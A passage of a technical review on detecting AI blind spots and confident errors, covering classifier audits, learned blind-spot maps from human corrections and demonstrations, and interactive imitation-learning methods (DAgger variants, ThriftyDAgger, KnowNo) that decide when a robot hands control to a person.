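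People don't have time to inspect every group, so Konforti and colleagues rank the groups by a score based on how similar their members are and how consistently the classifier gives them the same wrong answer. They multiply each score by 1 − exp(−*N*/*τ*), where *N* is the size of the group and *τ* is a constant. A group of size *τ* keeps 63% of its score, and one a tenth as large keeps less than 10%. Lowering the scores of small groups filters out noise, but it also pushes rare blind spots to the bottom of the list.

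### Using the errors that people find

These searches audit a fixed classifier. Attenberg and colleagues did not retrain theirs, and they warned that giving too much weight to a classifier's worst mistakes can damage its learning. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested retraining but did not test it.

Han and colleagues did retrain their classifier, which had to recognize six kinds of object. Its first 1,000 training pictures included only birds, zebras and trains, so it got every aeroplane, giraffe and clock wrong. To find suspect cases, a program took each picture the classifier had labelled confidently and listed the pictures most similar to it, first according to the classifier's features and then according to captions that people had written. The program added the pictures whose two lists disagreed most to the training data, with labels taken from the captions. Han and colleagues then retrained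 the classifier and repeated the process.

When the program added only the three missing kinds of object, which requires somebody to know what is missing, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round. Without this knowledge, the program took ten rounds to reach 0.82. The remaining errors on the new objects became less confident, until they resembled the classifier's errors on familiar ones, so retraining turned some blind spots into known unknowns. However, errors on the three original kinds of object rose from 2.8% to 5.6% of all predictions over nine rounds of the faster version, so a retrained classifier needs a new audit.

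Han and colleagues' results also support the case for coverage. With up to 500 added pictures, Bansal and Weld's method improved the classifier more than Han and colleagues' own, because it chose pictures that represented the missing objects more evenly. Beyond 500, Han and colleagues' method did better.

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) tried to repair errors that nobody had found yet. They showed confident errors to people or to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and asked for a likely cause and another cause that might produce different errors. The people or the model then wrote new training examples to fit both explanations. For comparison, Lippmann and colleagues retrained the same classifiers on the original errors with corrected labels. Each method added examples equal to about 2% of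 the training data.

The table gives the number of confident errors on test texts in which a program had swapped words to make the classifier fail.

| Classifier and task | Before | Corrected labels | Examples by GPT-3.5 | Examples by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whether two sentences mean the same | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| BERT, whether a film review is positive | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
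| BERT, whether a sentence answers a question | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| Llama 2, whether two sentences mean the same | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
| Llama 2, whether a film review is positive | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
| Llama 2, whether a sentence answers a question | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |

Across the tests, including a second set with altered letters, confident errors fell by an average of 23% with GPT-3.5's examples and 22% with people's. Corrected labels alone reduced them by 7% to 9%. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by at most about one percentage point. The human examples cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5's cost $46.

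People did best when they understood the task. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. Several participants misunderstood the question-answering task, and their examples left BERT with more confident errors than before. The classifiers are small and old, and the counts come from deliberately altered texts, so the results are weaker evidence about errors that arise naturally.

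Designers can also use a description of a group of errors without retraining the classifier. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest turning off the classifier's predictions for new cases in groups where it has proved unreliable. A person could then decide those cases. In the example with 200 pictures, handing over the white animals with upright ears and the brown animals outdoors would catch all 75 errors, but it would also hand over 25 pictures unnecessarily. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would work only for new cases that resemble the ones people had already checked.

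## Simulated experiments in learning a map of blind spots from human labels

The searches described so far audited classifiers, which make one decision at a time. An agent that acts over many steps is harder to audit because its actions determine which situations it meets next, several actions may be acceptable in the same situation, and some mistakes are catastrophic. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave these reasons in 2018 for not simply applying the bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They developed a different method, which they extended in 2020. In their method, an oracle labels some of the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. The agent uses these labels to learn a map that gives every observation a probability of being a blind spot, and it asks for help where that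 probability is high.

### What the map predicts

The agent trains in a simulator and then acts in a world containing details that its observations leave out. Let *s* be a real situation, *O*(*s*) the observation the agent receives, and *π*(*o*) the action it has learned to take on observation *o*. Let *A*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if action *a* is unacceptable in situation *s*, and 0 if it is acceptable. An observation is a blind spot, written *B*(*o*) = 1, if

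*A*(*s*, *π*(*o*)) = 1 for at least one real situation *s* with *O*(*s*) = *o*.

Otherwise *B*(*o*) = 0. The map estimates the probability that *B*(*o*) = 1, not the probability that the agent is about to make a mistake. For the car that acts well next to large white vehicles 999 times in 1,000, a perfect map would give a probability of 1, but the chance of an error is 0.1%. The map's output therefore can't replace the error probability in Chow's rule. A car that asked for help at every blind spot would ask all 1,000 times.

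Ramakrishnan and colleagues predict blind spots instead of retraining the agent because its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, gives only one action for each observation. That is not enough in aliased situations, which look the same to the agent but require different actions. In 2019, they added that learning the right action can take much more data than learning where the errors are. Retraining makes more sense when the agent can tell the situations apart, and many robot experiments use human interventions for retraining.

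### Two kinds of misleading label

With corrections, a step counts as "unacceptable" if the oracle interrupts the agent and "acceptable" otherwise. With demonstrations, a step counts as "acceptable" if the oracle's action matches the one the agent would have taken and "unacceptable" otherwise.

Both kinds of feedback suffer from state representation noise, which comes from aliasing. The oracle judges the real situation, but the agent can only attach the label to the observation it received, so one observation may have both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels. This noise can make a blind spot look safe for a long time.

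Demonstrations add action mismatch noise, which makes safe observations look like blind spots. If the oracle passes an obstacle on the left and the agent would have passed it on the right, the agent records an "unacceptable" label even though both routes are fine. Corrections don't have this problem because the oracle judges the agent's own action.

The two kinds of feedback also cover different situations. A good demonstrator avoids dangerous situations, so the agent sees few of the ones its own policy would lead to. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five kinds of feedback to separate the effect of noisy labels from that of coverage.

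| Feedback | What determines the situations | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The agent's actions, until the oracle interrupts | Whether the agent's action is acceptable |
| Demonstrations | The oracle's actions | Whether the two actions match |
| Reviewed demonstrations | The oracle's actions | Whether the agent's action is acceptable, which the oracle checks after a mismatch |
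| Random situations, judged | Chance | Whether the agent's action is acceptable |
| Random situations, compared | Chance | Whether the two actions match |

Random situations are useful for comparison but rarely practical, since nobody can drop a car into arbitrary moments of real traffic.

### Combining contradictory labels

The next step is to decide which observations are probably blind spots. A majority vote is a poor way to do this. As Matheson explains, if the system acts correctly nine times out of ten in some situation, the vote will classify that situation as safe.

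Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979 and is common in crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same item and some of them make mistakes. It estimates three things together: the share of observations that are blind spots (the prior), how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label (the confusion matrix), and the probability that each observation is a blind spot. It works as follows:

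1. Start by setting each observation's blind-spot probability to its share of "unacceptable" labels.
2. Estimate the prior and the confusion matrix as if those probabilities were correct.
3. Recalculate each observation's probability from the new prior and matrix, using Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose demonstrations give three observations ten labels each, with zero, one and six mismatches. Their starting probabilities of being blind spots are 0%, 10% and 60%, which average to a prior of 23%. The algorithm weights the labels by these probabilities and estimates that blind spots produce a mismatch 53% of the time and safe observations 14% of the time. Bayes' rule then raises the probability for the observation with six mismatches from 60% to 99%. It cuts the probability for the observation with one mismatch from 10% to 0.5%, so the algorithm treats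 that mismatch as a harmless difference in style.

When the labels come from corrections, a reliable oracle never labels a safe observation "unacceptable", so one row of the confusion matrix is known in advance. The remaining question is how strongly "acceptable" labels alone suggest that an observation is safe.

Suppose 10% of observations are blind spots, and one observation has received ten "acceptable" labels and no others. If blind spots yield "acceptable" labels 70% of the time, the chance that this observation is a blind spot is

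0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.9 × 1) = 0.3%.

If they yield "acceptable" labels 99% of the time, the chance is still 9%, hardly lower than before the oracle gave any labels.

The algorithm estimates a single rate of "acceptable" labels for all blind spots, although some hide a danger far more often than others. In this example, if the average blind spot yields "acceptable" labels 70% of the time, ten such labels will lower the estimated probability of a blind spot to 0.3%, even for an observation that hides a danger once in 100 times. The algorithm is therefore most likely to dismiss the rare dangers.

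### From labels to a map

The combined labels cover only the observations that came up while the oracle was giving feedback. To extend the map to the rest, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the data and whose predictions are pooled. They weight each example by the confidence that the Dawid–Skene algorithm assigns to its label.

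Blind spots are usually rare, so a forest that labelled everything safe could be right most of the time. To prevent this, the program oversamples the blind spots until the forest trains on equal numbers of blind spots and safe observations. If 50 of 1,000 labelled observations are blind spots, it uses each one about 19 times. It tries random settings for the forest and keeps those with the best average F1 score in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

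Oversampling makes the forest predict blind spots too often. To correct this, the program sets aside 30% of the data before the final training and chooses a threshold at which the share of flagged observations in this reserved set matches the prior. If the prior is 5% and the reserved set has 300 observations, the threshold flags 15 of them. An error in the prior therefore directly affects how often the agent asks for help.

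Like the bandit search, the map depends on errors clustering, because the forest can generalize only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe.

### Two games with a hidden danger

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on versions of two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. It observes only the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's position. In the simulator, the agent earns more the closer the paddle is to the fruit. In the "real" version, some of the fruit falling on the right side is bad, but the agent can't tell it from good fruit. When the fruit is bad, the agent earns more by moving away and loses 100 points if it is directly underneath.

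In the Flappy Bird experiment, the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes and learns in the simulator to fly high and swoop down. In the "real" world, the pipes are steel or copper, which look the same to the agent. Low copper pipes cause strong winds, so the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them, while it gains only 10 for passing a pipe.

Both games meet the condition that dangers go together with something visible. Bad fruit falls only on the right, and the windy pipes are close to the ground. In Catcher, the map could therefore learn to mark observations in which the paddle is close to a fruit on the right. An agent that asked for help only in unfamiliar situations, as in the theory of Plaut and colleagues, would have little reason to ask about bad fruit if it had already seen good fruit in all the same positions.

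The oracle was a program that had trained with full information about the real version of each game. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in Flappy Bird.

The table gives F1 scores for Catcher. "Labelled" refers to observations that came up during feedback, and "new" to the rest.

| Feedback | Strict, labelled | Strict, new | Lenient, labelled | Lenient, new |
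|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With a strict oracle, random sampling gave F1 scores above 0.99, compared with about 0.48 for corrections on labelled observations. The gap comes from which situations the agent gets labels for, not from noisy labels, because judged random situations and reviewed demonstrations have the same kind of label and still scored 0.996 and 0.476. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

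The Dawid–Skene step did much better on random situations than a majority vote or training on every raw label. It only equalled the majority vote on demonstrations from a lenient oracle, which contain many harmless mismatches.

### Asking for help during the game

A map is useful only if it leads the agent to ask for help at the right moments, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent play the real version and ask the oracle for the best action whenever the map flagged its observation. These are the results for Flappy Bird.

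| Method | Strict: reward | Strict: handover rate | Lenient: reward | Lenient: handover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asking | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
| Demonstrations | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |

With corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on 14% of steps. That is a good result for a limited number of questions, but a reward of −125 means the bird still often flew into danger.

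The agent did worse when it learned from reviewed demonstrations than when it never asked for help, even though reviewing removes false alarms from the labels. Early in each demonstration, the oracle flew low where the agent would have flown high. The lenient oracle judged that flying high was still acceptable at that point, so the map marked those observations as safe. The agent then flew high without asking and reached situations that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, the mismatches would have stayed in the data as "unacceptable" labels, and these false alarms would have made the agent ask for help early enough.

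The same thing happened in Catcher. Ordinary demonstrations from a lenient oracle produced a poor map, with an F1 score of 0.209 on labelled observations, but the agent earned a high reward because it asked for help at every kind of mismatch. F1 scores and rewards can therefore rank the methods differently.

The threshold also gave equal weight to missed dangers and needless questions, although a danger in these games carried a 100-point penalty. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a lower threshold could raise the reward but also the number of questions.

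### Gaps where the overseer steps in

Labels from corrections miss the situations that a good overseer prevents. In Catcher, the oracle steers the paddle away before it gets under a bad fruit, so the agent receives no labels for the most dangerous positions. If a later game begins with the paddle near a bad fruit, the map doesn't cover that position, and the agent may not ask for help.

To check this explanation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent collect labels without being steered away. The agent played much better with the resulting map. Collecting labels this way would be unsafe with a real car, so they looked for a substitute.

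To solve this, they had the agent learn from the corrections data how one observation leads to the next, and then spread each "unacceptable" label to the observations the agent would probably have reached. Suppose the oracle interrupts when the paddle is three steps away from a fruit and moving towards it. The agent predicts that the paddle would have been two steps away, then one, then directly underneath, and marks those positions as "unacceptable" too.

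In Catcher, spreading the labels gave results similar to unsupervised play, without the danger. In Flappy Bird, it brought the reward closer to that of always asking. The method can mark safe observations as unsafe, but a few extra questions usually do less harm than a missed danger. It also depends on accurate predictions of where the agent would have gone, which are harder to make for a car in traffic than for a paddle. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) also applies human interventions to predicted future states, but uses them to train a new policy.

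Combining different kinds of feedback can also fill gaps. Ramakrishnan and colleagues started with 250 labels from demonstrations in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, then added increasing numbers of corrections. In both games, the combination earned more reward than demonstrations alone. This suggests using easily collected demonstrations first, followed by a short period of close supervision. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) goes further by choosing a different form of feedback for each region of the agent's world. It reports efficient learning in four simulated domains, though the agent learns a reward function rather than a map of blind spots.

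### Imperfect teachers and imperfect training

In the 2018 experiments, the demonstrator always took the best action and the agent had fully mastered the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in 2020, using a demonstrator that picked at random among the acceptable actions and an agent that stopped training early. The table shows the results in Catcher with 50,000 labels.

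| Demonstrator's choice | Agent's training | Accuracy of combined labels | F1, labelled | Reward | Handover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Complete | 0.477 | 0.134 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Any acceptable action | Complete | 0.929 | 0.628 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Best action | Cut short | 0.388 | 0.333 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Any acceptable action | Cut short | 0.944 | 0.481 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

The less consistent demonstrator made the combined labels far more accurate, even though it produced more harmless mismatches. In safe observations, the best-action demonstrator always agreed with the agent on the left of the screen, where the game was the same as the simulator, but sometimes differed harmlessly on the right. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which sorts observations into two groups, separated those with no mismatches from all the others, so it grouped many safe observations with the blind spots.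 When the demonstrator varied its actions, mismatches appeared everywhere, and the blind spots stood out because they had more of them.

More accurate labels didn't lead to more reward. With the varied demonstrations, the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, so the threshold was too high and the agent asked too rarely. The forest itself performed well, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.60 for best-action demonstrations. When the researchers supplied the true share of blind spots, the agent trained on varied demonstrations earned much more than the agent trained on best-action demonstrations.

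Nobody would know that share in a real application, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried estimating it from a third of the labels, which came from best-action demonstrations. They used the rest, from varied demonstrations, to find the blind spots. This did much better than using varied demonstrations alone, partly because one error offsets another. Best-action demonstrations make blind spots look more common than they are, which makes the agent more cautious.

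According to the paper's abstract, relaxing the two assumptions helped the models perform better. That is true of the combined labels, but the reward fell from 44.9 to 17.7 when both assumptions were relaxed. It is also hard to compare a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, because the half-trained agent is worse at chasing fruit and so loses fewer points to bad fruit even if it never asks for help.

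These tests provide little evidence about human error, because the "imperfect" demonstrator never took an unacceptable action. A person who misses a danger, or grabs the wheel for no good reason, gives false labels. If the algorithm assumes that corrections are reliable, one false "unacceptable" label would permanently mark a safe observation as unsafe. *ROVE* (2026), a more recent method for humanoid robots that people operate remotely, treats human interventions as mixed in quality.

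### When the person has blind spots too

In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' 2019 paper, the helper has blind spots too, and the agent can perceive the relevant details but has learned to ignore them. The method uses the simulator to find the person's weaknesses and demonstrations to find the agent's:

1. A simple statistical model learns to predict the person's actions from everything the agent can perceive. The program keeps the features that improve this prediction and that the agent has been ignoring.
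2. For situations in the simulator, where the agent is an expert, the program predicts what the person would do. If that action is much worse than the agent's, it labels the situation a blind spot of the person.
3. For situations in the demonstrations, the program looks for disagreements between the agent's action and the one it predicts for the person. If one of the ignored features is present, it labels the situation a blind spot of the agent. If not, it assumes that the person made a slip.
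4. Two random forests learn from these labels. One gives the probability *p*ₐ that a new situation is a blind spot of the agent, and the other the probability *p*ₕ that it is a blind spot of the person. The agent acts if *p*ₐ is no higher than *p*ₕ, and otherwise the person acts.

Before step 4, the program must estimate how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world, because simulated data are plentiful and demonstrations are scarce. Let *a* be the share of situations that are blind spots of the agent, *h* the share that are blind spots of the person, and *n* the share that both can handle. The method assumes the simulator contains only the last two kinds, so the rate of human blind spots there is *h*/(*h* + *n*). Likewise, the rate of agent blind spots in the demonstrations is *a*/(*a* + *n*). If both rates are 20%, then *a* and *h* are each a quarter of *n*. Since the three shares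 add up to 1, *n* is about 67%, and *a* and *h* are about 17% each.

One of the two tests was a simulated three-lane motorway. The agent had never trained with ambulances, and the "person" had never driven near trucks. Trees were green in the simulator and red in the real version, a difference added as a distraction. The method earned nearly as much reward as a hand-off policy trained directly in the real version, and much more than the agent or the person alone. Without step 1, the program treated red trees as a sign of agent blind spots and always gave the person control.

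Another test added random mistakes to the person's systematic errors. The method's reward fell, but less than the alternatives' did, because it gave the agent more control in situations that both the agent and the person could handle.

The "person" in these tests was another trained program. The method also assumes that no situation is a blind spot for both, although an ambulance and a truck can easily be on a motorway at the same time. If *p*ₐ is 0.90 and *p*ₕ is 0.95, the rule leaves the agent in control even though neither is likely to cope. Slowing down or stopping might be better, but the rule doesn't include either option. Performance also depends on how well the agent perceives the relevant details. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a feature that recognizes 30% of ambulances. The system could hand over in those cases, but the other 70% would stay hidden unless another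 feature revealed them.

### Telling a blind spot from carelessness

Not every error that an overseer records comes from a blind spot. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with the Generative Error Model. In this model, an observer who sees everything and knows the best action in every situation studies a person or system that makes mistakes, to find out which features that actor cannot perceive. The answer affects the repair, because a missing feature calls for a new sensor or indicator, while carelessness calls for training or reminders.

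In the model of how errors arise, the actor can't perceive certain features and fills them in with assumptions. It then takes the best action for the assumed situation, except for a fraction of the time, called the execution noise, when it acts at random. Given records of situations, actions and errors, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of hidden features and noise level.

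Suppose an actor should avoid red objects but heads for all five that it encounters. If it can see colour and goes wrong 10% of the time at random, the chance of this is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If it can't see colour and assumes every object is green, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Five errors of the same kind are therefore strong evidence of a blind spot. A single error is much weaker evidence, because the chances are then 10% and 90%.

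In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, a trained program collected green objects and avoided red ones, but could not see colour. From 100 records, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct list of hidden features. It estimated the noise badly, assigning the highest probability to 40% when the true figure was 10%. Including noise in the model still helped, because when the noise was fixed at 1% and the program acted erratically, the model attributed the program's random errors to blind spots it did not have.

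The other test involved real people, who had two minutes to study recipes for three dishes and then made 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen, with a short look at the menu after every five. The kitchen contained 14 ingredients, and the researchers made salt and sugar impossible to tell apart. Of 2,420 recorded actions, about 24% were errors. Confusion between salt and sugar accounted for 7 percentage points of this, and other mistakes for 17.

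The model identified exactly the right two hidden features for about 30% of participants, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. This is impressive given how much other error there was, but the researchers had narrowed the search to the locations of ingredients, with at most three hidden. The model also correctly inferred that people who reached for the salt mostly believed it was sugar.

This is better evidence about human behaviour than the game experiments provide, but the people were making the errors rather than overseeing a machine. The observer must also know the true state of the world and the best action, which is realistic for someone watching an AI pilot in a flight simulator but much less so on a public road. Even with that knowledge, a blind spot with little noise and no blind spot with a lot of noise may explain the records equally well.

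### From small games to robots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not test the map with real overseers. People react slowly, so a correction may arrive several steps after the action that prompted it, and the agent would have to work out which action the person objected to. People also provide fewer labels than simulated overseers. At one label per second of watching, the 50,000 labels in the 2020 experiments would take about 14 hours of continuous attention, even though each observation in the game contains only three numbers.

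Camera images also pose a problem because the Dawid–Skene algorithm needs several labels for the same observation, and a car's camera will almost never record exactly the same image twice. The researchers suggest grouping similar images first, but the groups would then determine which labels the program combines. A grouping that put ambulances with white vans would create aliasing that the camera did not have.

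Newer robot projects use human takeovers, which resemble corrections, to learn to predict failures. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a failure detector partly on records of when an operator took and released control. It does not use the raw takeover record as a label, partly because the person, not the robot, is acting during a takeover. The training gives less weight to the period from shortly before the takeover until the operator releases control, and lowers the robot's target score gradually. Only 20% of the training frames have these noisier labels, so the detector still relies heavily on failures people marked by hand.

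Such detectors can have trouble with failures that are hard to see. *UniIntervene* (2026) compared its method with a rival system that used a learned failure predictor. The predictor's F1 score for deciding when to intervene was 0.33 when a robot inserted a memory module into a computer and 0.25 when it folded a towel. The predictor might have done better if its own designers had tuned it for these tasks. But it received images from two cameras and was trained on data from the same tasks, so the low scores are a reason not to expect the results from Catcher to carry over to physical work.

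## Robot experiments with human intervention

Many robot researchers retrain a policy on a person's interventions instead of mapping the policy's blind spots. Their methods grew out of imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy a person's demonstrated actions.

### How small errors compound

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose a robot learns to drive along a corridor from someone who always stays in the middle. If the robot drifts towards a wall, it has no example of steering back. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

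Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Suppose the robot's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in situations that the expert visits. Over a task of *T* steps, the robot can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average when it acts alone, because the first mistake can come at any step and can spoil every step after it. In an example they cite, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and the expected number of mistakes is

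(*T* + 1)/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / (4ε).

With ε at 1%, this gives about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps, 9 in 50 and 29 in 100. Without compounding, 100 steps would produce one mistake.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the robot gets itself into:

1. The expert does the task, and the robot trains on the recorded situations and actions.
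2. The robot does the task with its current policy, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. The robot adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains on the whole collection.
4. The robot and expert repeat steps 2 and 3, and the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can control the robot part of the time, because a poor policy would mostly lead it into situations that a better policy would never reach.

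Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and data, the total cost of at least one of the policies exceeds the expert's by at most about *uT*ε′, plus a constant. Here ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small, and the limit grows roughly in proportion to the task length *T*. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is quadratic again.

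DAgger can expose confident errors because the expert labels every situation, whether or not the robot is uncertain. But it can't repair aliasing, and it lets the robot act on its errors before the expert's labels affect its behavior. That was harmless in the tests by Ross and colleagues, which included a racing game and Super Mario Bros., but it would be dangerous on a road.

### Who decides on the handover

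Later methods let the expert take control during the task. In a human-gated method such as HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot throughout and decides when to step in, so they can stop an error even when the robot is confident. In a robot-gated method, the robot determines when to request help, which frees the expert for other work. If those requests depend only on the robot's own uncertainty estimate, confident errors will get through.

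Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combined two tests. The robot's policy is an ensemble of networks, and the robot may act only if

- the variance of the networks' proposed actions is at most χ (the doubt test), and
- the squared distance between their average action and the expert's is at most τ (the discrepancy test).

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, while the expert would steer at 25 degrees. The variance is only 0.4, so the robot passes a doubt test with any reasonable threshold. But the squared discrepancy is 15², or 225, so the expert takes over if τ is 25. The discrepancy test catches this confident error only because the expert has already supplied the correct angle. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on this rule, has the expert supply an action at every step. This avoids the delay while a person decides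 whether to take over, but gives the expert as much work as in DAgger.

Menda and colleagues compared the tests in simulation, with programs as the experts. In a task where the robot had to balance a pendulum, they set each test to let the robot act in the same share of situations. The doubt test kept the robot close to situations the expert had labelled. The discrepancy test alone also let it act in scattered situations where its action happened to match the expert's, and many of these were dangerous. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt test on its own again did better than the discrepancy test on its own. Using both tests gave the best joint performance of robot and expert, but improved the robot's own learning only slightly, and only at some settings.

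The doubt test relies on the assumption that unfamiliar situations are dangerous and familiar ones are safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where even an expert has to pass close to danger. If a robot has seen many demonstrations of a bottleneck, its measured doubt may be low there even though it lacks the precision to get through.

### Asking within a budget

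*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a test for such bottlenecks. Novelty is the variance of the ensemble's proposed actions, as in the doubt test. Risk is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task from the current situation, discounted so that later success counts for less. The robot hands control to a person if either number exceeds its threshold. It takes control back once its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

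The user chooses a budget, such as asking for help on 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values in situations the robot has already visited. Novelty and risk have separate thresholds, so the total can approach twice the budget. In a simulated task with a 1% budget, novelty triggered handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Such a threshold also depends on how situations rank, not on how dangerous they are, so it flags the riskiest 1% even if every situation is safe. If 10% of situations are dangerous, it misses most of them.

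In the simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps with a person available. Hoque and colleagues tested the trained robots alone and with human help.

| Method | What triggers a handover | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per successful training run |
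|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Nothing | 24/100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted discrepancy | 24/100 | 17/20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted discrepancy, with longer interventions | 48/100 | 11/20 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | The person's judgement | 57/100 | 20/20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Risk | 49/100 | 12/20 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Novelty | 49/100 | 18/20 | 7.8 |
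| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73/100 | 20/20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger's robot performed best without human help, but it also received more than twice as many human actions per training run as HG-DAgger's. The person was in control for about 42% of the steps in its successful training runs, because the budget limits how often the robot asks for help, not how long the person helps each time. The additional data can't fully explain the result, because the version without the novelty test also received more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse.

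The risk test is the part of ThriftyDAgger best suited to detecting confident errors. When a ring is wedged against the side of the cylinder, the networks may predict similar next movements even though the robot is unlikely to succeed. But the estimate of *Q* comes from earlier attempts at the same task, and Hoque and colleagues say it should be trusted only in situations similar to those in its training. The test can therefore detect familiar kinds of failure but can't reliably detect new ones.

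In a physical test, a surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. After training on 25 demonstrations, the robot failed all 15 trials. After further training with human interventions, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With human help, both succeeded in all 15 trials. This is encouraging, but a robot that fails 18% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding 15 times in a row.

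Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game between requests, and with HG-DAgger they watched all three robots throughout. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger or LazyDAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. So although a person watching a robot can in principle catch errors that it doesn't flag, this advantage shrinks when they have to divide their attention among several robots.

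### Keeping every plausible action

None of these thresholds guarantees a particular success rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that provides such a guarantee for robots whose plans come from a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

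For each instruction, the language model suggests four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To set a threshold for these probabilities, the designers collect calibration scenes and label the correct action in each. They choose the threshold so that the correct action's probability meets it in the desired share of scenes, with a small adjustment for the number of scenes. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that meets the threshold. It acts if only one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

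Suppose the designers want the right action to survive in at least 80% of scenes. In nine calibration scenes, the model gives the correct action these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10.

The adjustment multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8 and rounds up to a whole number, which gives 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest probability, 0.30. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other nine, its correct action is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of ranking eighth or higher and meeting the threshold.

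Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both meet the threshold and the robot asks. But if it gives the metal bowl 0.90 and the plastic bowl 0.05, only the metal bowl does, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee allows this because the correct action can be missing in up to 20% of scenes, and all of those could be confident errors.

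Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 scenes and used a stricter version of the guarantee, which holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each calibration run by the lowest probability assigned to any of its correct actions, so that one threshold could cover the whole run.

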